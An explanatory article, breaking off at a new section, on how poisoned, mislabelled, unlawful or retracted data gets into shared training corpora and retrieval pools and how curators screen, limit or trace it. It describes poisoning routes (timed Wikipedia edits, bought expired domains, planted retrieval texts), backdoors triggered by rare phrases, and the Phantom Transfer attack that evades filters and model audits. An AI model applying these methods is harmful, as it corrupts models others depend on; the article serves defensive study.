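# Removing contaminated contributions from shared training and retrieval data pools

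## What is a shared data pool, and how does bad data get into it?

A shared data pool is a collection of data from many people, organisations or websites that AI developers use either to train models or to supply documents for a model to read before it answers. Examples include public web archives, open collections of images and code, the joint datasets of hospitals or banks, and the document stores that search assistants use. Some of the data is contaminated, which means it is poisoned, false, mislabelled, unlawful or retracted, whatever the contributor intended. To clean a pool, somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to particular data, establish that the data is bad, hear the contributor's objections, delete the data, and deal with the models already trained on it. If the data is private, all of this has to happen without outsiders reading it.

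Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples in a dataset. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in billions of documents. After each batch of examples, the training program computes a gradient, a list showing how fast the error would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly. The program then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error on the batch, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Each example therefore has a small effect on the whole model, mixed with the effects of all the others. No part of the finished model corresponds to one contributor, so nobody can remove a contributor's influence the way they would delete a file.

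### Who can see, add and delete

Most of the open corpora used to train language models are drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplies all of FineWeb, a widely used filtered corpus, and 97% of the documents available to another corpus, Dolma 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can read such a corpus, and anyone who runs a website can add to it, often without knowing. A site's owner can tell the crawler, the program that collects pages, to stay away in future. But only the curators can remove a page from the corpus, and they can't remove it from copies that developers have already downloaded.

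Hospitals and banks often cannot put their records in one place because the law or commercial rivalry prevents it, but they can still train a model together. In 2021 Dayan and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen a COVID-19 patient will need, which 20 institutions trained without exchanging patient records. They used federated learning, in which each institution trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a coordinating server. The server averages the changes and sends back an improved model for the next round. Each institution can see, add and delete only its own records. This protects patients, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a hospital's scans are labelled correctly. Deleting a record from a hospital's data also does not change a model already trained on it.

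Parameter changes can reveal details of the records used to compute them, and cryptographic tools can hide more. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several servers jointly compute a result on data that none of them can read. Suppose a hospital wants to contribute the number 40. It sends 913, chosen at random, to one server and 127 to another. These add up to 1,040, which counts as 40 because everyone has agreed to drop the thousands. The other hospitals split their numbers the same way, each server adds up what it has received, and only the two totals are combined. Training also needs multiplication, which can use the same splitting but takes more messages between the servers.

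A commitment is a short value that a contributor computes from its data, usually with added randomness, and hands over or publishes. Nobody can recover the data from the value, and the contributor cannot later swap in different data that matches it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the contributor convince others that a statement about the hidden data is true without revealing anything else. For example, it can prove that every age in the committed file lies between 0 and 120. The proof establishes only that statement, so a recorded age of 47 passes even if the patient is 74.

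A retrieval pool is a store of documents that software searches when a user asks a question. The software passes the best matches to a language model, which reads them before answering. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with its search results, are an example. The search step, retrieval, commonly relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines the score of a text T for a question Q as S(Q,T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T produce the two embeddings and Sim measures how close they are. The retriever passes the k texts with the highest scores to the model.

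Anyone can add to a web-fed retrieval pool by publishing a page. In a company's internal store, employees add documents and administrators remove them. The operator can usually see every document in the pool. Deletion works far better in a retrieval pool than in a training corpus, because retrieving a document doesn't change the model's parameters. Once the document leaves the index, the next answer no longer draws on it.

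### Poison, mistakes, illegal files and retracted facts

Poisoning is deliberate contamination meant to change how a model behaves. The poisoner may want to make the model's answers worse in general, make it repeat one false claim, or plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase, is present. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned sample looks ordinary and has a correct label. The Phantom Transfer attack of 2026 also uses harmless-looking text. Someone who finds ten poisoned samples has therefore probably missed others from the same source, and removing only those ten may leave the backdoor working. The remedy has to cover the rest of that contributor's data and then the model.

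If a hospital's export script shifts a column by one row, the resulting labels are as wrong as deliberately falsified ones. But the hospital will normally help correct them, so expelling it would needlessly discard the sound data in its records. Random errors also do less damage than deliberately chosen ones. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) contrasts large neural networks' tolerance of a great deal of random label noise with the minute amount of adversarial noise needed to plant a targeted mistake. The shifted column falls somewhere between these cases because the error is accidental but not random.

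Unlawful material can do harm even when it is accurate. A stolen medical file or an image of child abuse does harm by being in the pool, and correcting it doesn't help. Investigators found images of child abuse among the roughly five billion captioned images indexed by LAION-5B. Every copy of such material has to be removed, including copies held by other developers, no matter how well a model trained on it performs.

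Retraction poses another problem, because the data was acceptable when it was added. In 2010, *The Lancet* retracted the 1998 paper that had linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. By then many other pages had repeated the claim, so removing the paper from a corpus would leave most instances of the claim in place. In a retrieval pool, deleting the paper may even be a mistake, because someone who asks about the affair is better served by the paper with its retraction notice attached. Curators need prompt notice of retractions and a record of which entries depend on the retracted one.

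Nobody can tell from a wrong label alone whether a tired radiologist or a saboteur wrote it. For most clean-ups, it is enough to show that the data is bad, without also showing that its contributor meant harm.

### The routes in

Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, is a standard part of language corpora. Volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average, so an edit made at a random moment will seldom reach a training set. Carlini and colleagues noticed in 2023 that Wikipedia's official snapshots copy articles in a predictable, documented order. An attacker could work out to the minute when a given article would be copied and make a false edit just before. Volunteers would then repair the live page, but the snapshot would keep the false version permanently. Zou and colleagues cite the resulting conservative estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents are vulnerable to malicious edits.

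The same 2023 work found a weakness in datasets that contain only an index. LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, is a list of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the web domains expire between indexing and download, and anyone can then buy them and serve different images from the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions, which are fixed in the index, but can choose domains whose captions suit the purpose. In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, then checked which expired domains were for sale. For $60 they could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M. For $1,000 they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more vulnerable because more of their domains had expired.

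Their remedy was to publish a cryptographic hash with each address, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Such a hash works like a cryptographic commitment, except that it isn't meant to keep the contents secret. Six of the ten datasets adopted these checks. But resizing a picture also changes its hash, so users who reject every mismatch discard harmless images along with malicious ones.

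In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, but people now attempt it openly. In January 2026 Futurism, relaying a report by The Register, described Poison Fountain, a campaign whose organisers say they want to damage machine intelligence because they regard it as a threat to humanity. Participating website owners set their servers to pass requests from AI crawlers to the project's feed, which generates new text and code with deliberate errors for each visit. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) date the tool's release to December 2025. They collected 2,000 of the tool's responses in August 2026, and three annotators found at least one defect, such as broken logic, a misused programming interface or an invented fact, in 68% of a sample of 322.

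The public filters used to prepare training code for StarCoder2, an open code model, would have let through 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code on GitHub. The filters check form, and the Poison Fountain code is well formed. But it may still not reach a training corpus. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that run Poison Fountain or one of two similar tools, but only one page in FineWeb. That page came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. They did not trace the data beyond the corpora, and whether it has made any deployed model worse is unknown.

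Poison Fountain also makes it harder to tell who contributed what. Between February and June 2026, its developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, each of which took effect at once on every participating site without any action by the site's owner. When a generated page enters the archive, its domain name therefore belongs to someone who did not write the text and may never have seen it. The same problem arises when a lapsed domain gets a new owner, and in comment sections, where strangers write on pages they do not own.

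Uploads are a more direct route, particularly for code, because corpora such as StarCoder2's draw on public repositories. A tool called Slopinator already wraps Poison Fountain's output in repositories and uploads them to GitHub. Contributors can also work openly. The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian state propaganda, publishes in bulk. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the disinformation research group DFRLab, counts 37 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, a tiny part of an archive of billions of pages. DFRLab nevertheless considers it almost certain that the articles will skew models' answers on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. That forecast still needs to be tested on trained models.

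When a pool restricts its membership, the danger comes from members. Zou and colleagues mention an insider who plants a document in a company's private store. An attacker might also infiltrate the outside contractors who sell training examples to developers, and someone who steals a hospital's login can submit records under the hospital's name. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the models of hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets than the big chatbots because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. The article offers no measurements, but its reasoning is sound for joint training, where the partners cannot see one another's data.

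### How little is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Researchers used to express the size of an attack as a percentage, which implies that large models are fairly safe, since 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could place. The team, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. With three runs of each set-up, they trained 72 models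 in total.

Every poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which is high when the tokens are improbable. An increase of 50 already means the text is visibly garbled.

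The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, raising perplexity after the trigger by more than 200. The largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. A second backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. So did attacks on fine-tuning, the later and shorter round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data for an attack to work. Consistent with this, packing many poisoned samples into the same batch made the attack less efficient in their experiments.

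The figure of 250 is now widely quoted, often without its conditions. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning and safety training that commercial models undergo, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for harder behaviours such as writing insecure code or evading safety rules. Most importantly, the researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get them past crawlers and filters, and Anthropic regards that access as the attacker's main constraint.

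Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment planted in a public comment section reaches a corpus by multiplying three factors. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in stored copies of the pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters used for Dolma 3. The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to land 250 comments, which is feasible with an automated commenting program. The estimate probably overstates the attacker's chances, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites and so did not face their spam defences. The comparison with 250 is also loose, because the planted comments averaged under 40 words, whereas the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

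The same team then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When such text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of test cases, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean examples shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6, so ordinary post-training removes much of the effect of poison aimed at beliefs, at least in small models. Another common step, having a model rewrite web text before training on it, was less effective against this poison. Rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

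Poisoning a retrieval pool takes far less bad data. PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, is designed to make a language model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. The retriever must rank a planted text among the top k, and the model must give the wrong answer after reading it. Each planted text therefore has two parts, one that makes the whole text resemble the question and one that argues for the false answer. Adding five such texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones produced the chosen answer for 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set. The attacker in this test could not read the store or query the retriever or the model.

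The size of the store hardly matters, because the planted texts compete only with the few documents that answer the same question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) identifies a weakness in PoisonedRAG, which works only when the poisoned texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. If the retriever returns five texts, five well-made poisoned texts can take every place, but two poisoned texts retrieved alongside three correct ones will usually fail.

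Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a single article for his personal website, ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating the claim. A day is too short for a company to retrain a model, so the page almost certainly reached the chatbots through retrieval, despite the post's title, and there was no accurate page on the subject to retrieve instead. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. There are a great many accurate pages about the president, but a retriever ranks pages by how well they match the question, and presumably very few of the accurate ones mention rabies.

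## Can bad contributions be caught before the pool is used?

Screening means checking data before anyone trains on it or adds it to a search index. The data hasn't yet caused any model to malfunction, so the curator has to guess how bad data will differ from good data and look for that difference. Screening misses bad data that doesn't fit the guess.

### What the checks look for

The simplest check is for exact copies: a curator computes a hash of every document and deletes documents whose hashes match. Near-duplicate checks compare short runs of words instead, so a page that differs from another only in its date still counts as a copy. These checks catch a false article that a contributor uploads 500 times, but not Poison Fountain's freshly generated text.

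Word-frequency checks look for words that are oddly common. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested one on datasets of requests and answers. For each word w they computed

ratio(w) = f_S(w) / (f_R(w) + c)

where f_S(w) is the word's share of all words in the suspect dataset, f_R(w) is its share in a reference dataset, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The filter deletes every sample containing a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would delete at most 5% of an ordinary dataset. The check works if the poison contains words that are rare elsewhere. It caught every sample carrying the trigger "BadMagick", with no false alarms. But it flagged nothing in an attack built on questions about Israeli dishes, presumably because the words in it are ordinary ones.

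Two methods from 2018 use a neural network's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering, in which the curator trains a model on the suspect data, runs every sample back through it and records the activations. An algorithm then divides the samples with each label into two groups by their activations, and a small, separate group is suspect. Suppose a poisoner has put a yellow sticker on pictures of stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". The network learns to recognise real speed-limit signs by their design and the poisoned ones by the sticker, so their activations differ even though they share a label.

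Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Madry, gives each sample a score instead. Let r_i be the activations of sample i, r̄ the average for its label, and v the direction in which samples with that label vary most. The score is ((r_i − r̄) · v)², and the curator deletes the samples with the highest scores. This works only if there are enough poisoned samples, far enough from the clean ones, to determine v. Both methods also need most samples to be clean so that the poisoned ones stand out.

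Huang, Gong and Reiter point out in *Mendata* (2023) that many backdoor detectors rely on poisoned samples being mislabeled and so cannot find clean-label poisoning. They add that false alarms waste sound data. They therefore propose altering suspect images instead of deleting them. Their software starts from a small, mostly clean reference set and makes limited changes to the other images until their features are distributed like those of the reference set. These changes should overwhelm any poison hidden in the images. They developed the method only for images.

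A language model can also judge samples. In Draganov and colleagues' version, GPT-5.1-mini first reads up to 1,000 random samples and lists suspicious themes, then checks every sample in the dataset against the list. The judge can detect poison only if it shows in a sample's meaning. This method too caught every "BadMagick" sample, but it flagged 7.8% of the samples in a clean dataset.

A judge that knows the attack can do much better. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt an older attack that hides the answer to a multiple-choice question in the name of a flower, with "Freesia" standing for B. When they gave GPT-5 the code, it removed all 1,035 coded samples and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones.

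### An attack that survives the checks

Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning, a 2025 finding that a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's preferences, even when the output is unrelated to those preferences. In the original experiments, the effect largely vanished when the two models came from different families. Draganov and colleagues wanted a version that works across families and in an ordinary dataset.

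The researchers began with Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 requests with answers, and had a "teacher" model write new answers. Hidden instructions told the teacher to love a target, which was the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Joseph Stalin. The visible request told it to be as brief as possible. The researchers then deleted every answer that matched any of roughly 100 patterns associated with the target. For the United Kingdom, these included "London", "sterling" and even "lovely". Another model rated each remaining answer three times for sympathy with the target, and the researchers discarded the answer if any rating was above zero. The remaining dataset looks like it teaches brevity. For instance, the pro-British answer to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit is "59°".

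The team fine-tuned four "student" models on such data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. It then asked each one, in 50 wordings, for its favourite country, religion, president or historical leader. When Gemma-3 was the teacher, the students named the target in 51% of their answers, averaged over the four students and four targets. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, the average was 37%, partly because its pro-Stalin dataset was ineffective. Students trained on equally brief answers from a teacher without the hidden instructions named the target less than 1% of the time.

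Draganov and colleagues count 11 data-level defences, one of which is a control that deletes 10% of the samples at random. They tested six of the 11 on all four students, using the data from Gemma-3:

| Defence | Share of poisoned samples flagged | Target named after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Random deletion (control) | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, attack unknown | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
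| Word frequency, with a clean version of the data for comparison | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Judge, attack unknown | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Judge told how the attack worked | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | none deleted | 36% |

The control scored five points higher than no defence, so differences of that size are probably noise. Only paraphrasing made a clear difference, and it left most of the effect in place. The informed judge had the target, the method and a list of things to look for, but it flagged only answers with some connection to the target, such as an expression of sympathy beginning "Oh, love". The filters flagged about as much of the poisoned data as of clean data, so they were not really detecting the poison.

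The team tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two related methods left the target in 30% to 82% of answers. This was a harsh test because these datasets, like most in the study, consisted entirely of poisoned answers and so had no clean majority. The team also took the representations from a general-purpose text encoder, whereas the 2018 methods use the activations of a model trained on the suspect data.

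The last defence was a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, which no actual defender would have. It sorted samples into five classes, one clean and one for each of the four targets, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The paper reports its accuracy as roughly 30% in the main text and 40% in an appendix. Deleting everything the classifier labelled as poisoned stopped the pro-Stalin attack completely, but the other three targets still appeared in 34% to 56% of answers.

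Nobody has identified what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn common associations between phrases and, say, Britain, and that the teacher's wording draws on them. Consistent with this, answers to more open-ended requests make stronger poison. A student trained on 5,000 answers to highly open-ended requests, such as to tell a story, named the target more than half the time, compared with under 20% for 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended ones.

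Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, Phantom Transfer depends on the percentage of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned samples. Mixing 2,000 poisoned samples with 3,000 clean ones was as effective as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Someone who supplies 0.1% of a large pool therefore has little to gain from the attack in its current form. The danger is greatest when a developer buys or downloads an entire fine-tuning dataset from one source, or when one contributor supplies a large part of a small pool.

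Auditing the trained model worked better than screening the data, at least against the plain attack. The auditors asked the models simple questions, such as what they were loyal to, and had GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of the four pro-Reagan models, compared with 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned Gemma-3. It often could not identify the problem, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of its explanations for any model. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over many steps, scored the poisoned models close to the clean one.

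The researchers also made a backdoored version, which favours Catholicism mainly when Reagan comes up. Half of its training data was clean. Simple questions now raised suspicion in 80% of evaluations of Gemma-3 but in only 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2, and no explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. Someone who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to ask about Reagan and religion together.

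### Removing the whole contribution

If a contributor supplied 5,000 answers of this kind, the informed judge would flag between 70 and 290 of them, and deleting those would leave more than 4,700 in place. If no single sample can be identified as bad, it makes sense to remove everything the contributor supplied.

To do that, the curator needs a record of who supplied each sample, and the record has to survive merging, filtering and reformatting. Draganov and colleagues likewise recommend combining provenance records with tests of whole datasets and audits of the trained model. The curator also needs evidence about the contribution as a whole, and could get it by fine-tuning one small model on that contribution alone and another on comparable data from a trusted source, then asking both the same questions. The audit results suggest that this would expose a plain preference but could easily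 miss a backdoor.

A poisoner can respond by dividing the data among several accounts. Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 Mini on answers drawn half from Gemma-3 and half from GPT-4.1, and the trained model still named the target in 22% to 44% of its answers, depending on the target. Contributions that seem to come from different authors can therefore push a model in the same direction, and removing one would leave the rest of the poison.

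Removing a whole contribution also discards its sound data. This loses little if the contribution is a few thousand brief answers that any model could write. But if a hospital supplied the only scans of a rare tumour, the curator has good reason to demand stronger evidence of contamination before removing them.

### Splitting the data and voting

A curator who cannot find the bad samples can still limit their effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k partitions and trains one classifier on each. The classifiers vote on each new image, and the class with the most votes wins. A hash of each sample decides its partition, so adding or deleting one sample never moves another. Training must also be repeatable, so the method sorts the samples and fixes the random seeds. An added sample can then change only one classifier.

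With 1,000 partitions, 600 classifiers might vote for "cat" and 400 for "dog". One bad sample enters one partition and can at worst switch one classifier from cat to dog, which shrinks the margin of 200 votes by two. After 99 bad samples the vote is still at least 501 to 499, so the answer cannot change. Exactly 100 could produce a tie, which Levine and Feizi settle by a fixed order of the classes. In general, if the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, any number of bad samples below (n₁ − n₂)/2 leaves the answer unchanged. Editing an existing sample counts as one deletion and one insertion and can affect two partitions, so in this example only up to 49 edits are certain to leave the answer unchanged.

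The guarantee holds whatever the bad samples contain, and nobody has to recognise them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the guarantee extends to backdoors only if the trigger does not fool classifiers trained on clean data. If a sticker hides so much of a stop sign that even a clean model misreads it, the vote would be wrong without any poisoning.

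Partitioning lowers accuracy because each classifier trains on so little data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, 1,000 partitions left about 50 pictures for each classifier, and the vote was right only 44.5% of the time. With 50 partitions, accuracy rose to 70.2%, and for half of the test images the vote was guaranteed not to change if up to nine training samples (0.018% of the set) were inserted or deleted. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples, so with 1,200 partitions the vote was right 95.9% of the time, and for half of the test images the guarantee covered up to 448 insertions or deletions.

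Partitioning reduces accuracy much less if only the labels are in doubt. Every classifier can then learn general features from all the images and use labels only from its own partition. On CIFAR-10, this gave 89.0% accuracy with 1,000 partitions, and half of the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. The method suits a hospital consortium that trusts its scans but not the diagnoses attached to them.

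Later work has refined the scheme without removing the trade-off. Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), gives stronger guarantees by splitting the data into smaller pieces and using each piece to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, splitting and voting already come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided the classifiers learn from as few examples as any method can.

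For shared pools, the main weakness is that the guarantee is based on the number of poisoned samples, and a single contributor may supply thousands. Ten thousand poisoned images from one source would reach practically all of the 1,000 partitions. The curator could hash the contributor's name instead, so that everything from one contributor lands in the same partition. By the same arithmetic, it would then take at least 100 bad contributors to overturn a vote of 600 to 400. But this requires many contributors and identities that are hard to fake. An attacker who can open 100 accounts could overturn that vote, and web domains are poor identities, as Poison Fountain shows. A consortium of six hospitals would have only six voters, and even a five-to-one vote would be sure to withstand only one bad hospital.

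### Honest contributors with unusual data

In federated learning, the server can limit each member's influence when it combines their parameter changes, an approach called robust aggregation. Suppose five hospitals propose to change a parameter by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 5.0. The last value raises the average to 1.24, far above what the other four hospitals proposed. The median is 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 if the last hospital sent 5,000. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum, another common rule, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours.

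These rules protect the model if honest updates resemble one another and malicious ones stand out, but neither is guaranteed. A hospital's images reflect the patients of its region, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes, so honest updates can point in quite different directions. The hospital that proposed 5.0 may be malicious, or it may be the only one that treats children. An attacker can also stay within the normal range. *Fairis* (2026) discusses attacks that make a model less fair to some groups while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged, and a rule based on distance does not measure fairness.

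The best evidence on who is made worse off by robust rules comes from *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), a single-author preprint. Most earlier tests divided a standard dataset among 20 to 100 artificial clients. Malkani used three medical datasets with their real divisions: heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer records from six regions and skin images from six centres. Across 54,214 training runs, Malkani compared ordinary averaging with seven robust rules and made different institutions the attacker in turn.

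Robust rules that gave every institution equal weight consistently reduced the influence of whichever one sent the most atypical updates. In the heart data this was the Swiss hospital, the smallest, with 30 training records, 6% of the total. In the other two datasets it tended to be larger institutions, and the correlation between an institution's size and its influence was between −0.35 and −0.77. The rules can therefore discount institutions with a lot of honest data as well as small ones, whether or not anyone is attacking.

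Weighting the institutions by their number of records creates another problem. One centre holds 53.4% of the skin images, so it alone determines the weighted median, and the defence fails if that centre turns malicious. Some rules also don't work in groups this small. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants to tolerate f bad members, so a consortium of four hospitals cannot use it against even one.

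Several remedies help honest outliers to some extent. The *ByzFL* (2025) software can make updates more alike before it applies a robust rule, for example by mixing each one with its nearest neighbours. Malkani points out that a similar technique, which first combines updates in random groups, is impossible with four hospitals. *FUSE* (2026) covers training methods that enlarge the updates of clients whose data the model handles badly, so that it learns more from them. These updates look like an attack if judged by size alone. The FUSE filter, which relies on a small trusted dataset, still rejected up to 9.7% of these honest submissions.

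Members can also test one another's updates. In *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019), the server averages updates in small batches and sends each average to other clients to test on their own data. The clients report which classes of data the model gets right, and the server gives less weight to batches that fail. An honest hospital with unusual patients can pass this test even if its update looks strange. But the scheme needs several clients to have data from each class. If only one hospital has cases of a rare disease, the others can't test what the model learns about that disease from its update.

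Malkani also measured how much accuracy a group loses without one of its members. For each attack, he trained a matching model that left the attacker out. When the largest skin-image centre turned malicious, accuracy under the better rules fell by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because the centre's honest data was missing, and by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack itself. In the heart data, losing the largest hospital's records lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points. His models were simple, so the figures may differ for large networks. A consortium that expels its largest member should still expect a substantial loss of accuracy, even when the expulsion is justified.

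## How is a trained model's fault traced back to its training data?

A strange mistake by a trained model may reveal contaminated data that got past screening. Suppose a driving system reads a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as "speed limit". In traceback, an investigator starts from that input and the wrong answer, then searches for the training data that caused the mistake.

Practical methods for tracing a fault either remove training data in large groups or give each sample a responsibility score, a number used to rank samples by how much they appear to have caused the fault. Both approaches need the training data, the model and the training program. Retraining the model without one sample at a time, to see whether the fault disappears, would take 50,000 training runs for 50,000 samples and would probably find nothing. If 500 stickered pictures planted the backdoor, the other 499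 will keep it working when one is removed. Testing every possible group of samples is also impractical, because each extra sample doubles the number of groups.

### Removing data in groups

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) proposes discarding data that didn't cause the fault, one group at a time, until only the data that caused it is left. Each round has three steps.

The first step is clustering. For every sample x still under suspicion, the software computes

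∇_θ ℓ(F(x), NULL)

where F is the trained model, θ the parameters of its last layer, and ℓ the loss, which is high when the model gives the stated answer a low probability. NULL is an answer that gives every class the same probability, as if the model had learned nothing about x. The gradient therefore indicates how the last layer would have to change to forget x. Samples that taught the model the same thing should need similar changes, so a standard algorithm splits the samples into two groups by the similarity of their gradients. Shan and colleagues also tried an attack designed to give poisoned and clean images the same activations, and the gradients still separated them.

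Next comes approximate unlearning. Retraining the model without one of the groups would be slow, so the software fine-tunes it instead. Call the group D₁ and the whole training set D. The fine-tuning looks for parameters that minimise

Σ ℓ(F(x), NULL) over D₁ + Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over the rest of D

where y is a sample's label. The model should come to know nothing about the group while still answering correctly on everything else. The result, F⁻, stands in for a model that never saw the group.

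The last step is pruning. The software gives F⁻ the faulty input x_a and checks its loss for the wrong answer y_a. If

ℓ(F⁻(x_a), y_a) ≤ ℓ(F(x_a), y_a)

then the wrong answer is at least as likely without the group, and the software marks the group as innocent. It then splits the remaining samples again, and it stops when it can discard nothing more.

In a test with a yellow-square backdoor, the average loss for the wrong answer was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean group lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), because the poisoned data then made up a larger share of what remained. Unlearning the poisoned group raised the loss to 6.91 (0.1%).

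Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 faults in each of nine tests, which covered six attacks on image and malware classifiers. Precision, the share of flagged samples that were really poisoned, was at least 98.4%. Recall, the share of poisoned samples that the method found, was at least 96.8%. Each trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics card. Recall was among the lowest for a backdoor triggered by ordinary glasses, but the missed photographs contributed little to the attack. Repeating the attack without them reduced its success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs were removed.

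An attacker who knows the method can add samples whose gradients fall between those of poisoned and clean data. Adding 10,000 such samples to a face-recognition dataset lowered precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also lowered the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

Even a clean model makes ordinary errors, and an attacker can fool it by subtly altering its input. Shan and colleagues expected that unlearning either group would disturb such mistakes, so the software would find nothing to prune and could report that poisoning was not the cause. It reported this for all the ordinary errors and altered inputs they tried, 100 for each combination of dataset and cause.

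These results come from favourable conditions. In the main backdoor tests on images, 10% of the training data was poisoned, far more than most contributors to a large pool could supply. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that the method performs worse on unbalanced data, such as a hospital's scans when healthy ones far outnumber diseased ones. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, add that the fine-tuning shortcut differs considerably from real retraining, which an attacker could exploit, and that duplicated poison can cause errors in any method based on removal.

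### Comparing gradients

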